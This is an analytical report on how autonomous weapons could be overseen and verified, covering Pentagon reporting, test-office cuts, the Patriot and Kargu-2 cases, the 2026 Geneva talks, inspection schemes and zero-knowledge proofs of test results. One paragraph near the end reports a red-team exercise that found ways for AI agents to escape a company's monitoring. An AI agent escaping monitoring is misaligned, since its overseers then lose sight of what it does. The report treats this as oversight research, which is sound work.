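Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons without waiting for questions, and the Congressional Research Service lists three such duties. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain the reasons. Each year until the end of 2029, the secretary must also send them a comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence policy act for fiscal 2026 added a requirement that the department tell Congress about waivers of senior review.

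None of these reports or notices appears to be public. Congress required the yearly reports in its act for fiscal 2025, so it should have received at least one by now. That report should show whether any weapon has been through senior review, which outsiders have been unable to determine since 2019. If the department has already rewritten the directive without publishing it, the committees should know.

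The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) points out that a separate law requires the Pentagon to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website. The law exempts classified material, which presumably makes up most of a report on autonomous weapons. But the department could still publish the number of weapons approved, refused and waived each year.

Even a full report would depend on how the armed services label their weapons. If the army labeled the example munition semi-autonomous because its rules allowed only tight search areas, the munition might never appear on the yearly list.

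### How much the test office still checks

In May 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E. He said it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and delayed the delivery of good weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. His memorandum estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. Former senior defence officials told the magazine that the cuts could get weapons into service faster but could also mean losing independent oversight.

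The published figures for these cuts differ. The Warren letter, citing GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), says that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. But the unit-by-unit figures in a table in that audit add up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The 126 may include posts that the table leaves out. On either count, the office lost about two-thirds or more of its civilian posts. The letter does not mention that the office had regained 15 of them by January 2026.

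Sources also disagree on the number of programmes under oversight. GAO gives 265 for fiscal 2024 and 173 for fiscal 2025, while POGO reports a fall from 251 to 152, probably because it compared lists from other dates. DOT&E says it merged some entries and dropped others, such as the Army's cancelled M10 Booker armoured vehicle, so part of the fall is due to bookkeeping.

The loss of capacity is better established than any of these totals. Officials who follow individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped, and they have less secure space for classified work. Some also feared that the armed services would move programmes to the fast-track buying route to avoid operational tests. The two-thirds budget cut requested for fiscal 2027 would shrink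 the office further, although the Senate's draft law would also have it check autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association notes. In the act for fiscal 2026, Congress had already required the department to request enough money for the office to do its job.

DOT&E (2026) sent its latest annual report to Congress on March 13. In fiscal 2025 the office approved 87 test plans and published 28 evaluations of particular systems. It assessed whether testing was adequate in 26 cases and judged it fully adequate in 16. Of the 11 systems whose combat effectiveness it could judge, it found four effective, or 36%, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. This is weak evidence that weapons are getting worse, because even at the old rate, four or fewer of 11 systems would be found effective about a fifth of the time. It is more worrying that the office lacked the data for a full judgement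 in ten of the 28 evaluations.

The report covers AI only briefly. It calls for more staff with the software and data skills to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems, and for better simulated ranges for autonomous systems. These gaps predate the cuts. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) describes an earlier annual report in which the office warned that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to deal with AI.

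The office's public entries on ordinary weapons show what it can disclose. It reported that most of the Army's new M250 automatic rifles, when fitted with their new sight, failed to keep it aligned during trials. It also reported that a new Patriot radar was unreliable and took too long to set up and move, but left the radar's performance against aircraft to a classified report. In a similar entry on the munition, the office might write that search mode performed poorly "in some operationally relevant conditions". That would prompt the public to ask about the conditions without revealing to an enemy that snow is one of them.

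### The removal of the test reports

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E took down the links to 25 years of these reports. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. An official told Responsible Statecraft that the office had moved the reports to a restricted network that requires a military access card. The official did not say whether future reports would be public.

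The worry about combining facts is legitimate, and classification rules have long allowed for it. A program that read 25 reports could probably find patterns that a hurried analyst would miss. But this is a poor reason to remove old reports, because any serious adversary would have copied them years ago. According to POGO, which has posted its own copies, anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the same website on August 17.

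Critics also say the removal is illegal. The law requires an annual report that is unclassified and free of dissemination controls, and Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always meant the public to have it. They want the old reports restored and the yearly releases resumed. The Pentagon had tried earlier, under President Biden, to mark the reports as controlled information, but gave up after a public backlash. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional and GAO analyst, complains that the office had already removed most of what made the reports useful.

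On October 5, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools for managing classification. In his memo, he blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and for eroding public trust. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, quotes an outside analyst who warns that such tools could also make mistakes faster. A program trained on past decisions might learn to withhold test results because officials usually withheld them.

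### Parliaments in Britain and Germany

British MPs have a weaker right to see secret test results than American committees do. The House of Commons Defence Committee can take evidence in private, but ministers decide what classified material it sees. The Intelligence and Security Committee has a statutory right to some secrets, but it oversees intelligence, and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports. The National Audit Office can demand defence ministry documents and publishes its findings, mostly on cost and delay. Britain has no office like DOT&E that must by law tell Parliament whether a weapon works.

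A House of Lords committee examined AI in weapons at length and published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. It relied largely on witnesses and written submissions. These gave it enough evidence to question the government's policy, but could not have shown, for example, whether a recogniser confused tractors with tanks.

In Germany the minority has more power. The Basic Law gives the Bundestag's defence committee the powers of a committee of inquiry, and a quarter of its members can force it to investigate. It can then demand files and summon witnesses, in closed session if necessary. The committee used these powers in 2013, after the defence ministry abandoned the Euro Hawk surveillance drone because certifying it to fly would have been difficult and expensive. The Bundestag published the final report.

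If the munition were German, opposition members of parliament who suspected that nobody had run winter trials could probably get an answer without the government's agreement. In Britain, a minister could refuse to answer them. However, an inquiry is slow, and members have to suspect something before they can start one. An office like DOT&E reads test plans before the trials, while there is still time to add winter trials.

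### The Patriot's record in 1991

The fullest test of outside checking is the dispute over how well the Patriot air-defence system performed in the 1991 Gulf War, twelve years before its crews shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq. Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and Patriot crews tried to intercept them. On February 15, President George H. W. Bush told workers at a factory of Raytheon, the Patriot's maker, that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. The claimed success rate fell over the next year and a half.

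| Date | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | 41 of 42, or 98% | Scuds "intercepted", according to the president |
| After the war | About 80% in Saudi Arabia, 50% in Israel | Engagements the Army called successful |
| April 1992 | About 70% and 40% | The same, after the Army re-examined its evidence |
| September 1992 | About 25% | Warhead kills in which the Army had high confidence |
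| September 1992 | About 9% | Engagements with the strongest evidence of a warhead kill, according to GAO |

The Patriot's reported success rate fell partly because the measure of success changed. An Army general told Congress in 1992 that the president's figure had been correct, because "intercepted" meant that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. People on the ground wanted to know whether the warhead still exploded. The Iraqi missiles often broke up as they descended, so a Patriot could hit a falling fuel tank while the warhead kept falling.

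For their 1992 report, *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*, GAO's auditors could read the Army's classified evidence. They found strong support for a warhead kill in about 9% of the forty-odd engagements, or about four. This support included recovered Scud debris, or radar data indicating that a Scud had been disabled after a Patriot exploded nearby. Other engagements may also have succeeded, but the evidence was too weak to tell, so the 9% figure is not the Patriot's success rate, although it is often quoted as one.

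Secrecy was only part of the problem. Much of the evidence was never recorded, so even an auditor with full clearance could not have reviewed it. GAO reported elsewhere that American commanders had portable data recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

GAO's auditors did much better when they examined a single failure. On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery there counted time in tenths of a second, and its software stored one tenth as a binary number that was too small by roughly a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. GAO published this explanation in 1992. By then the Army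 had corrected the software, and an enemy had little to gain from the details.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague George Lewis collected television footage of the engagements and studied it frame by frame. Their paper *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993) reported no clear case of a Patriot destroying a Scud warhead. In many clips, the Patriots exploded, the Scud flew on, and a flash followed on the ground. Postol had told Congress in April 1992 that Patriot's true success rate might be far below 10%, and possibly zero.

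Robert Stein of Raytheon and the physicist Peter Zimmerman were among those who objected. News cameras recorded about 30 frames a second. If the two missiles approached each other at three kilometres a second, the distance between them changed by 100 metres between frames, so the footage could not show whether a Patriot had exploded within the few metres that mattered. A single camera also cannot measure distance towards or away from the lens. Television crews had filmed only some of the engagements, and a flash on the ground could have been debris or a falling Patriot.

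Lewis and Postol had good answers to some of these criticisms. Objects filmed by a single camera can be farther apart than they look, so if the scale is known, objects that look 200 metres apart are at least 200 metres apart. An analyst also does not need to see the moment of interception if the warhead visibly lands and explodes afterwards. Sullivan and colleagues (1999), a group of physicists, reviewed the dispute in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* and rejected the main public criticisms of the video analysis.

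The television footage was good enough to refute a claim of near-perfect success for the Patriot, and it was strong evidence against the Army's later figures, but it could not establish that the Patriot never destroyed a warhead. Outside analysts were also unusually lucky in 1991, because the engagements took place in the night sky above cities full of television crews. Crews will seldom be there to film a munition attacking a vehicle in a field behind the front.

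A clearance could even hinder a critic. After Postol published his first critique, Pentagon investigators told him that it contained classified information, although he said he had worked from public sources. Because he held a clearance, he risked more by repeating his claims than a critic without one would have.

### What public traces reveal about autonomous weapons

Wreckage can show what a weapon can do. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that it had found an Nvidia Jetson computer module inside Russia's V2U drone. Such a module is powerful enough to run a learned recogniser on board, but a drone can also use one to navigate by comparing camera images with a map, so the part does not prove that the drone picks its own targets. An investigator who could extract the recogniser itself would learn far more.

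Video often reveals information that its publisher did not intend to release. If a recording from the munition showed a box around a vehicle before the operator touched anything, the software had probably detected the vehicle by itself. If the picture broke up several seconds before impact and the munition still hit a moving target, it was probably steering itself at the end. Neither clip would show who had chosen the target. Published videos are also a biased sample, because armies release the strikes they are proud of.

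Contract papers can be frank, since officials have to describe a problem before companies can offer to solve it. In August 2026 the Air Force asked industry for a better way to manage classified information. Lawrence reports that the Air Force admitted in its public notice to high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. A notice asking for pictures of farm machinery in snow would reveal just as much about the munition, though readers could not tell whether the army had found a fault or was just being careful.

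Information requests seldom produce findings. They tend to produce procedures, such as the heavily edited Australian rule on legal reviews. Analysts in the United States used to be able to check DOT&E's oversight list to see whether the office was following a given programme, but the link on its website now requires an access card.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of an autonomous weapon in combat came from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors an arms embargo. In March 2021 the panel described fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, when government-allied forces pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. It said drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives, had hunted those troops down. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, which it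 called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The panel described how the weapons were programmed, but it did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or a person whom one had killed. It published no flight log or recording that could show whether either had happened. Many news outlets reported that a machine had decided by itself to kill a person for the first time, a claim the panel had not made. STM, the manufacturer, said that an operator has to approve an attack, although it had advertised the drone's machine learning.

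The panel was well placed to show that the weapon had reached Libya, which is what mattered for the embargo. Determining which mode it was in is much harder. The example munition has the same parts and leaves the same crater in confirmation mode as in search mode, and a witness on the ground would see no difference. The operator's orders and the weapon's own records would distinguish the two modes, but the people who fired the weapon hold the orders, and the explosion usually destroys the records.

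### Why traces cannot supply a failure rate

A failure rate needs a count of failures and a count of attempts, and public evidence seldom contains either. Suppose an army launches 400 munitions in search mode. They destroy 200 tanks and 20 tractors, and the other 180 find nothing and crash. The munitions hit tractors in 5% of launches, or about 9% of attacks.

Analysts will see neither percentage. If the army releases 120 films of burning tanks and local people manage to photograph two of the tractors, fewer than 2% of attacks will appear from the public record to have gone wrong. If the army releases only 20 films and the fighting is near a village where people photograph ten tractors, the same weapon will appear to have gone wrong in 33% of attacks. More footage would not solve the problem unless the analysts knew what share of each kind of attack they were missing.

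Other failures leave almost no trace. Nobody films a munition passing over a tank it should have recognised, and a drone lying unexploded in a field may have run out of flight time, lost its way because of jamming, or broken down. Even a strike on a tractor is ambiguous, because an operator may have approved it, or soldiers may have been using the tractor to tow a gun.

Traces are much stronger evidence against an absolute claim. If a government says that its munition never attacks farm machinery, one well-documented case refutes it. Several cases in the same winter would give a legislator good reason to ask for the snow trials. The overseer who then read the classified file could serve the public well by releasing two numbers, the launches in search mode and the confirmed attacks on the wrong objects, without disclosing where or why the munition failed.

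## Information exchange and inspections with limited access

An overseer with security clearance reviews the records of the munition's snow trials on behalf of one country. Other governments may also want to know how the weapon performed, because they could face it in a war or because an ally might launch it over their farmland, but they have no right to see the records. In 2026 states agreed on more shared language about autonomous weapons than ever before, but they did not agree to any verification.

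### The Geneva text of September 2026

After three years of drafting elements of a possible instrument, a group of government experts in Geneva adopted a report by consensus on September 4. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries agreed to the result, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

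The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A few hours before the adoption, the group's chair said on the record that whether a system fits this description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The example munition would therefore fit even if the army promised to use only confirmation mode. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair also distinguished between a group of targets that the troops determined and a class of objects from which the weapon picks, much as the US directive does.

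The description may also cover more than its drafters intended. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the components only have to be "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. A scout drone that can pass vehicle positions to the munition might then count as part of the weapon, and states might have to review it too.

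The report uses the word "must" for legal reviews, but delegations disagree about what that adds. Türkiye, which like the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, said the word only restates each state's existing obligations. Ukraine had argued earlier in the week that weapons reviews were becoming an international standard, regardless of which states had joined the Protocol.

Delegates were still arguing about testing in the final week. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Australia and Mexico wanted the draft to call for "realistic" simulations, while Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary". The word "realistic" matters because simulated snow differs from real snow. Several delegations also wanted to require only that a weapon be "sufficiently" or "adequately" predictable.

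On the last day of UN talks on AI weapons, American and Russian diplomats forced out several safeguards, including a rule that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. A Chinese account of the same investigation, 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that they removed the requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation. It says each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

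According to the chair's later summary of what remained, people must exercise control and judgment to the extent needed to comply with the law, and states should reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, on the basis that its use and expected effects in different circumstances "can be understood". This is a weaker standard than reliability, because an army that knew its munition accepted 15% of tractors as targets in snow would still understand its effects. Türkiye stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct human control in every phase. This reading would allow search mode under jamming.

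In the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair's summary does not mention inspection. Türkiye went further and said nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

### The November conference and the 2023 declaration

The convention's Review Conference opened on November 16 and ran past its last scheduled day into the early hours of November 21. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened over the week. A clear majority backed it at first, but by two o'clock on the last morning the draft proposed only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions, and by half past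 three both had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not decide whether it will be binding.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls this a setback, which seems fair. The instrument needs consensus, so any state that does not want inspectors can keep inspections out of it.

In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. Endorsing states say they will take steps such as legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and test military AI rigorously throughout its life. They also say that their methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit by their own "relevant defense personnel". An army could therefore comply fully without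 showing a weapon's trials to anyone outside its own ministry.

### A treaty or national measures

By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). Austria, one of the states keenest to negotiate, told the preparatory meeting that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law. In March, according to another United Nations transcript, Belgium's delegate said that commanders demand systems with "predictable and controllable effects" because they will answer for what these weapons do, and that arms makers want guidance for similar reasons.

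Russia replied that existing law applies in full, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye does not want the Geneva text to become a step towards a binding instrument. The United States has generally preferred national rules and non-binding declarations. A defender of that preference can point out that Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote without waiting for anyone's consent, contains far more detail about testing than any draft in Geneva.

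The Pentagon's rules are detailed, but the detail does not help a foreign government, because the Pentagon both writes the rules and judges whether it has followed them. An inspector also needs a shared rule to inspect against, and there is none if every state chooses its own. A treaty would provide that rule but not necessarily an inspector, so those who want both have to negotiate for both. The convention's existing protocols have no inspectorate, and a ban on attacking without human approval, for example, would leave the munition's trial records as secret as they are now.

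### Exchanging procedures but not results

States could start by sharing how they review and test weapons without disclosing the results. In 2017, France and Germany proposed a political declaration with voluntary transparency measures. A Dutch and Swiss working paper that year argued for sharing information about how states conduct weapons reviews. Boulanin and Verbruggen of SIPRI also urged states to cooperate on methods of testing new technology. They expected openness to lead to more openness, since each published procedure would help another country set up reviews and make common standards easier to find.

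Some governments already share information about how they review autonomous weapons. Their experts met to do this in Sydney in 2023 and 2024, and again in March 2025. The draft that delegates debated in Geneva in September encouraged states to exchange practice voluntarily. Britain's delegate said this part of the legal-review paragraph had particular value because it could build confidence in other states' standards. The deletions reported in the press do not include this provision. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have let states withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

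Information exchange works best for testing rules that reveal nothing useful to an enemy. Two armies could agree, for example, that their testers will count distinct vehicles rather than repeated passes over the same one, split stored images by place and day, and test every vehicle recogniser on civilian machinery in each season. Neither army would reveal how its own weapon scored. A country with a few military lawyers and no machine-learning engineers could adopt all of these rules after a few meetings.

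As with any published procedure, outsiders could not tell whether an army followed the list. The states with the weakest reviews also have the least reason to attend such meetings, and officials who do attend might cite their attendance as evidence that a weapon is safe.

States could make information exchange harder to fake by checking the competence of test teams, much as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks laboratories. The OPCW, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, sends laboratories unknown samples and relies only on those that identify them correctly. States could circulate a harmless image recogniser with a planted fault, such as a tendency to misidentify tractors in snow, and compare which teams find it. This would show whether a country's testers are competent without access to any secret weapon, but not whether the army lets them test the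 real one.

### Managed access in chemical inspections

Further checks require an inspector to enter a secret site. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the best-developed rules for this. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection", in which OPCW inspectors examine a suspected site in another member state, including a military base. The accused government cannot refuse, but the OPCW's Executive Council can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Otherwise, the government must let the inspectors inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

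Under managed access, the host can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, or let inspectors choose a number of rooms to enter instead of opening the whole building. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the room isn't being used to violate the treaty. Inspectors visit declared sites routinely, but no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so governments have practised this part of the treaty only in exercises.

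Suppose two countries applied the same idea to the example munition. The army would give the inspectors an index of its 300 live trials, and they would draw 20 at random. For each, they would see the date, the place, the civilian vehicles present and what the munition would have attacked, with the camouflage and decoys blacked out. They could compare the dates with weather records, since a "snow trial" on a mild day would be suspicious. They would also ask whether every limit in the legal opinion appears in the soldiers' instructions, and report yes or no. They should ask the same questions about every season, because asking only about snow would reveal the weakness.

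If 30 of 300 test records were false, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. If only three were false, the chance would drop to about 19%. Random checks would therefore probably detect widespread fabrication but miss a few doctored results.

A more basic problem with the comparison to chemicals is that test records are easier to hide. A nerve agent leaves traces on pipes and in soil that a government cannot reliably remove in 108 hours. An official could delete a file in a second, leave a failed trial out of the index from which the sample is drawn, or keep a second set of results on a server in another city. Chemical inspectors also need to find out only whether a banned substance is present, which they can do without learning much else. An inspector judging whether the munition's trials were realistic would need the decoy records that the host had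 blacked out.

### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. If a state promises to dismantle a warhead, others will want to know that the object in the container is a warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal its design. Engineers therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. A sealed device measures the radiation and compares it with agreed criteria, such as whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium. It then shows the inspector a green or red light without revealing the measurement.

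The host and the inspector both have to trust the device that measures the warhead. The host worries that it will leak the design, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a pass. One remedy is for them to design the device together and build several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the copy that measured the warhead. If the host has rigged every copy, dismantling one reveals it. If the host has rigged one in ten, the inspector has only a one in ten chance of measuring with a rigged copy.

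Britain and Norway developed an information barrier together from 2007, partly to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in checks on warheads. In one exercise they swapped roles, so that Norway played the nuclear-armed state, and used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. No arms-control treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead.

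For the munition, the sealed device would be a computer without a network connection. The army would load the recogniser, and the inspector would load images that the army had not seen. A green light would mean that the recogniser had accepted no more than an agreed share of civilian vehicles as targets in any season.

| | Managed access | Sealed device |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector sees | Twenty trial records with parts blacked out | A closed computer and a light |
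| What the inspector asks | Did the army run the trials it claims, and pass every limit on to its soldiers? | Does this recogniser meet the agreed standard in every season? |
| What the inspector reports | How many records matched the claim, and what the host refused to show | Pass or fail, and what kinds of images the test contained |
| What could go wrong | The host leaves failed trials off the index | The host loads a different recogniser |

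The most serious difference from a warhead is that software can be replaced after the inspection. A warhead's owner cannot change the radiation that plutonium emits, but an army could load a conservative target-recognition model for the inspection and send a less conservative one to the troops. Cryptographic fingerprints might let inspectors check that the deployed model is the one they examined.

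A red light would also reveal more than it appears to. An inspector who could run the box on images of one camouflage net after another would soon learn which net works. Twenty runs of the inspector's choosing, each with a yes-or-no answer, can distinguish among about a million possibilities. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the mixture of images beforehand and allow very few runs. The army would surely try a similar test in private first and decline the inspection if it expected to fail, so a refusal would also reveal information.

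The standard may be harder to agree on than the hardware. Physicists can say what counts as weapons-grade plutonium, but no two governments have agreed what share of tractors a weapon may mistake for tanks. Even with an agreed standard, the green light would cover only the recogniser, not whether an operator's order to stop arrives in time.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two AI companies have recently tried an arrangement that relies less on sealed boxes and more on people. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

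| | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI | Outside reviewer of a secret US weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six people | Agreed with each evaluator | Whatever officials accept that the reviewer needs to know |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Officials can remove anything classified or controlled |
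| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays | Only after a security review |

Of the two arrangements, Anthropic's gives more generous access on paper, although the company gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. It is too early to judge either arrangement by its results, but an earlier, shorter exercise at OpenAI is encouraging. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that two researchers with deep access spent three weeks testing how the company monitors its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring, and some training runs that had no monitoring at all when they started. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to such runs for its most capable models. A reviewer who saw only the company's written procedure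 might have missed both problems.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks, but the two differ in legal authority and freedom to publish. American bank examiners have legal powers that a bank cannot withdraw, but they keep most of their findings confidential. METR, an evaluator that works at the company's invitation, can publish its findings.

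### What a defence ministry would have to change

Before an evaluator from a nonprofit could take part, the Pentagon would have to grant them a security clearance and change the rule that keeps outsiders off the working group for senior reviews. Somebody outside the weapon programme would have to decide what the evaluator needs to know. If the munition's own managers decided, they could provide the results of the summer trials and withhold the winter results as irrelevant.

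The evaluator would also need the test images, the trial logs and the chance to run the recogniser on new pictures. A summary from the programme would cover only what its managers had noticed.

Redaction would be the hardest practice to copy from evaluations of company systems. A company can waive its own confidentiality, and an evaluator who publishes too much probably faces a contract dispute. Publishing classified test results can lead to prison, so weapons evaluators would be cautious even where the law allowed them to publish. A ministry could list in advance what it may remove, such as the names of decoys and the conditions in which the weapon fails, and set a deadline for removing it. It could also let evaluators state publicly whether the redactions change their conclusion.

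Better still, the ministry could approve the possible verdicts before the evaluation starts. For example, the evaluators might be allowed to publish one of four sentences: the weapon met its standard in all the conditions tested, it met the standard only with limits on use, it failed to meet the standard, or there was too little evidence to judge. Officials would have cleared all four before anyone knew which would apply, so they could not later withhold an unfavourable verdict by claiming it was secret.

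This would help citizens more than foreign governments, which might not believe an evaluator chosen and cleared by the weapon's owner. Allies could place engineers in each other's test teams, since many already have agreements for sharing secrets and buy the same weapons. Rivals would hardly accept that, so the sealed computer is more plausible for them, provided that someone can prove which recogniser is inside it.

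## Proving test results without showing the tests

Rival governments could rely on a sealed test computer only if someone could prove which recogniser was inside it. With existing cryptographic tools, a defence ministry could prove to anyone, even an enemy, that a particular recogniser reached a stated score on a particular set of images, while keeping both the recogniser and the images secret. These tools cannot prove that the images were a fair test, so someone with access to the images still has to vouch for that.

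### Fixing the claim before the test

A commitment is a short string of letters and digits that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. The ministry makes one by running the file through a hash function, a program that turns any file into such a string and always gives the same string for the same file. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the original string.

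A hash alone does not hide a short secret. If the ministry hashed a pass mark between 0 and 500, an outsider could hash all 501 numbers and see which string matched. The ministry therefore adds a long random number before hashing, and reveals that number only if it later opens the commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses "binding" to mean that the ministry cannot swap the file afterwards, and "hiding" to mean that nobody can work out what is in it.

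For the example munition, the test might go like this:

1. The ministry commits to the recogniser, including its threshold, and enters the fingerprint in a numbered public log.
2. A cleared overseer, the keeper of the test images, commits to a collection that the developers have never seen. It holds 4,000 different tractors in each of four seasons and 4,000 tanks, all labelled.
3. The ministry publishes the pass mark for tractors. Of 500 tractors in each season, the recogniser may accept no more than eight as targets. It also commits to a secret mark for tanks.
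4. A public source of random numbers picks 500 tractors for each season and 500 tanks.
5. The test runs. The ministry publishes a zero-knowledge proof of the result, or a secure enclave signs it.
6. Anyone who wants to can check the proof or signature against the published fingerprints.

The tractor mark has to be public, because a pass against a secret mark would tell outsiders almost nothing. The tank mark can stay secret. It would help an enemy estimate how often the munition misses, and someone worried about farmers does not need it. (A real test would also include ambulances, lorries and wrecks.)

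The outsider learns only whether the munition passed. The recogniser that accepted 15% of tractors in snow would accept about 75 of the 500 winter tractors and fail. The ministry should publish a single result for all four seasons, since separate results showing a pass in three would reveal to an enemy that the munition fails in the fourth.

### Frauds that the protocol exposes

| Fraud | What exposes it |
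|---|---|
| Testing a cautious recogniser and claiming the result for another | The fingerprints differ |
| Relaxing the tractor mark after seeing the score | The log shows the earlier mark |
| Leaving out images the recogniser got wrong | The proof has to cover every image that the random numbers picked |
| Running many tests and reporting the best one | The log shows every attempt |

The last fraud, running many tests and publishing only a pass, is the easiest to commit without feeling dishonest. Suppose a recogniser really accepts about 2.9% of tractors in snow and does well in the other seasons. It has roughly a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the ministry runs 20 tests on fresh images, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If it then published only the pass, it would be reporting a real test but misleading outsiders. With a log, they would also see 19 failures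 or 19 entries without a result. To keep the overall chance of a lucky pass at 5% across 20 tests, the chance of passing each one by luck would have to be only 0.26%.

The log works only if the ministry cannot tune its recogniser on the keeper's images beforehand, so the keeper should release them only after the ministry has logged the recogniser.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses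 nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the buckets match in all nine pairs, they probably match in the tenth too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob cannot tell what it was because he does not know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

For a recogniser, the ministry's computer writes every step of the calculation as an equation. It encodes the numbers as polynomials, formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1, and commits to them. If all the equations hold, two polynomials built from those numbers are identical. If even one equation is false, the two differ, and different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. A checker compares them at one random point out of p, so a false proof survives with a probability of at most

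d / p

With d at ten million and p at about 10^76, that is one chance in 10^69. The ministry also mixes random numbers into the polynomials, so no one can learn anything about the recogniser from the values it reveals at the chosen point. In practice the ministry computes the point by hashing the commitments, so anyone can check the proof years later without the ministry's help.

Some of these proof systems need a set of shared starting numbers, and anyone who knew how the numbers were made could forge proofs. To prevent this, many parties make them together. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) mentions a set with more than 75 contributors, which is secure if at least one of them was honest. If two rival states both contributed, each would have to trust only itself.

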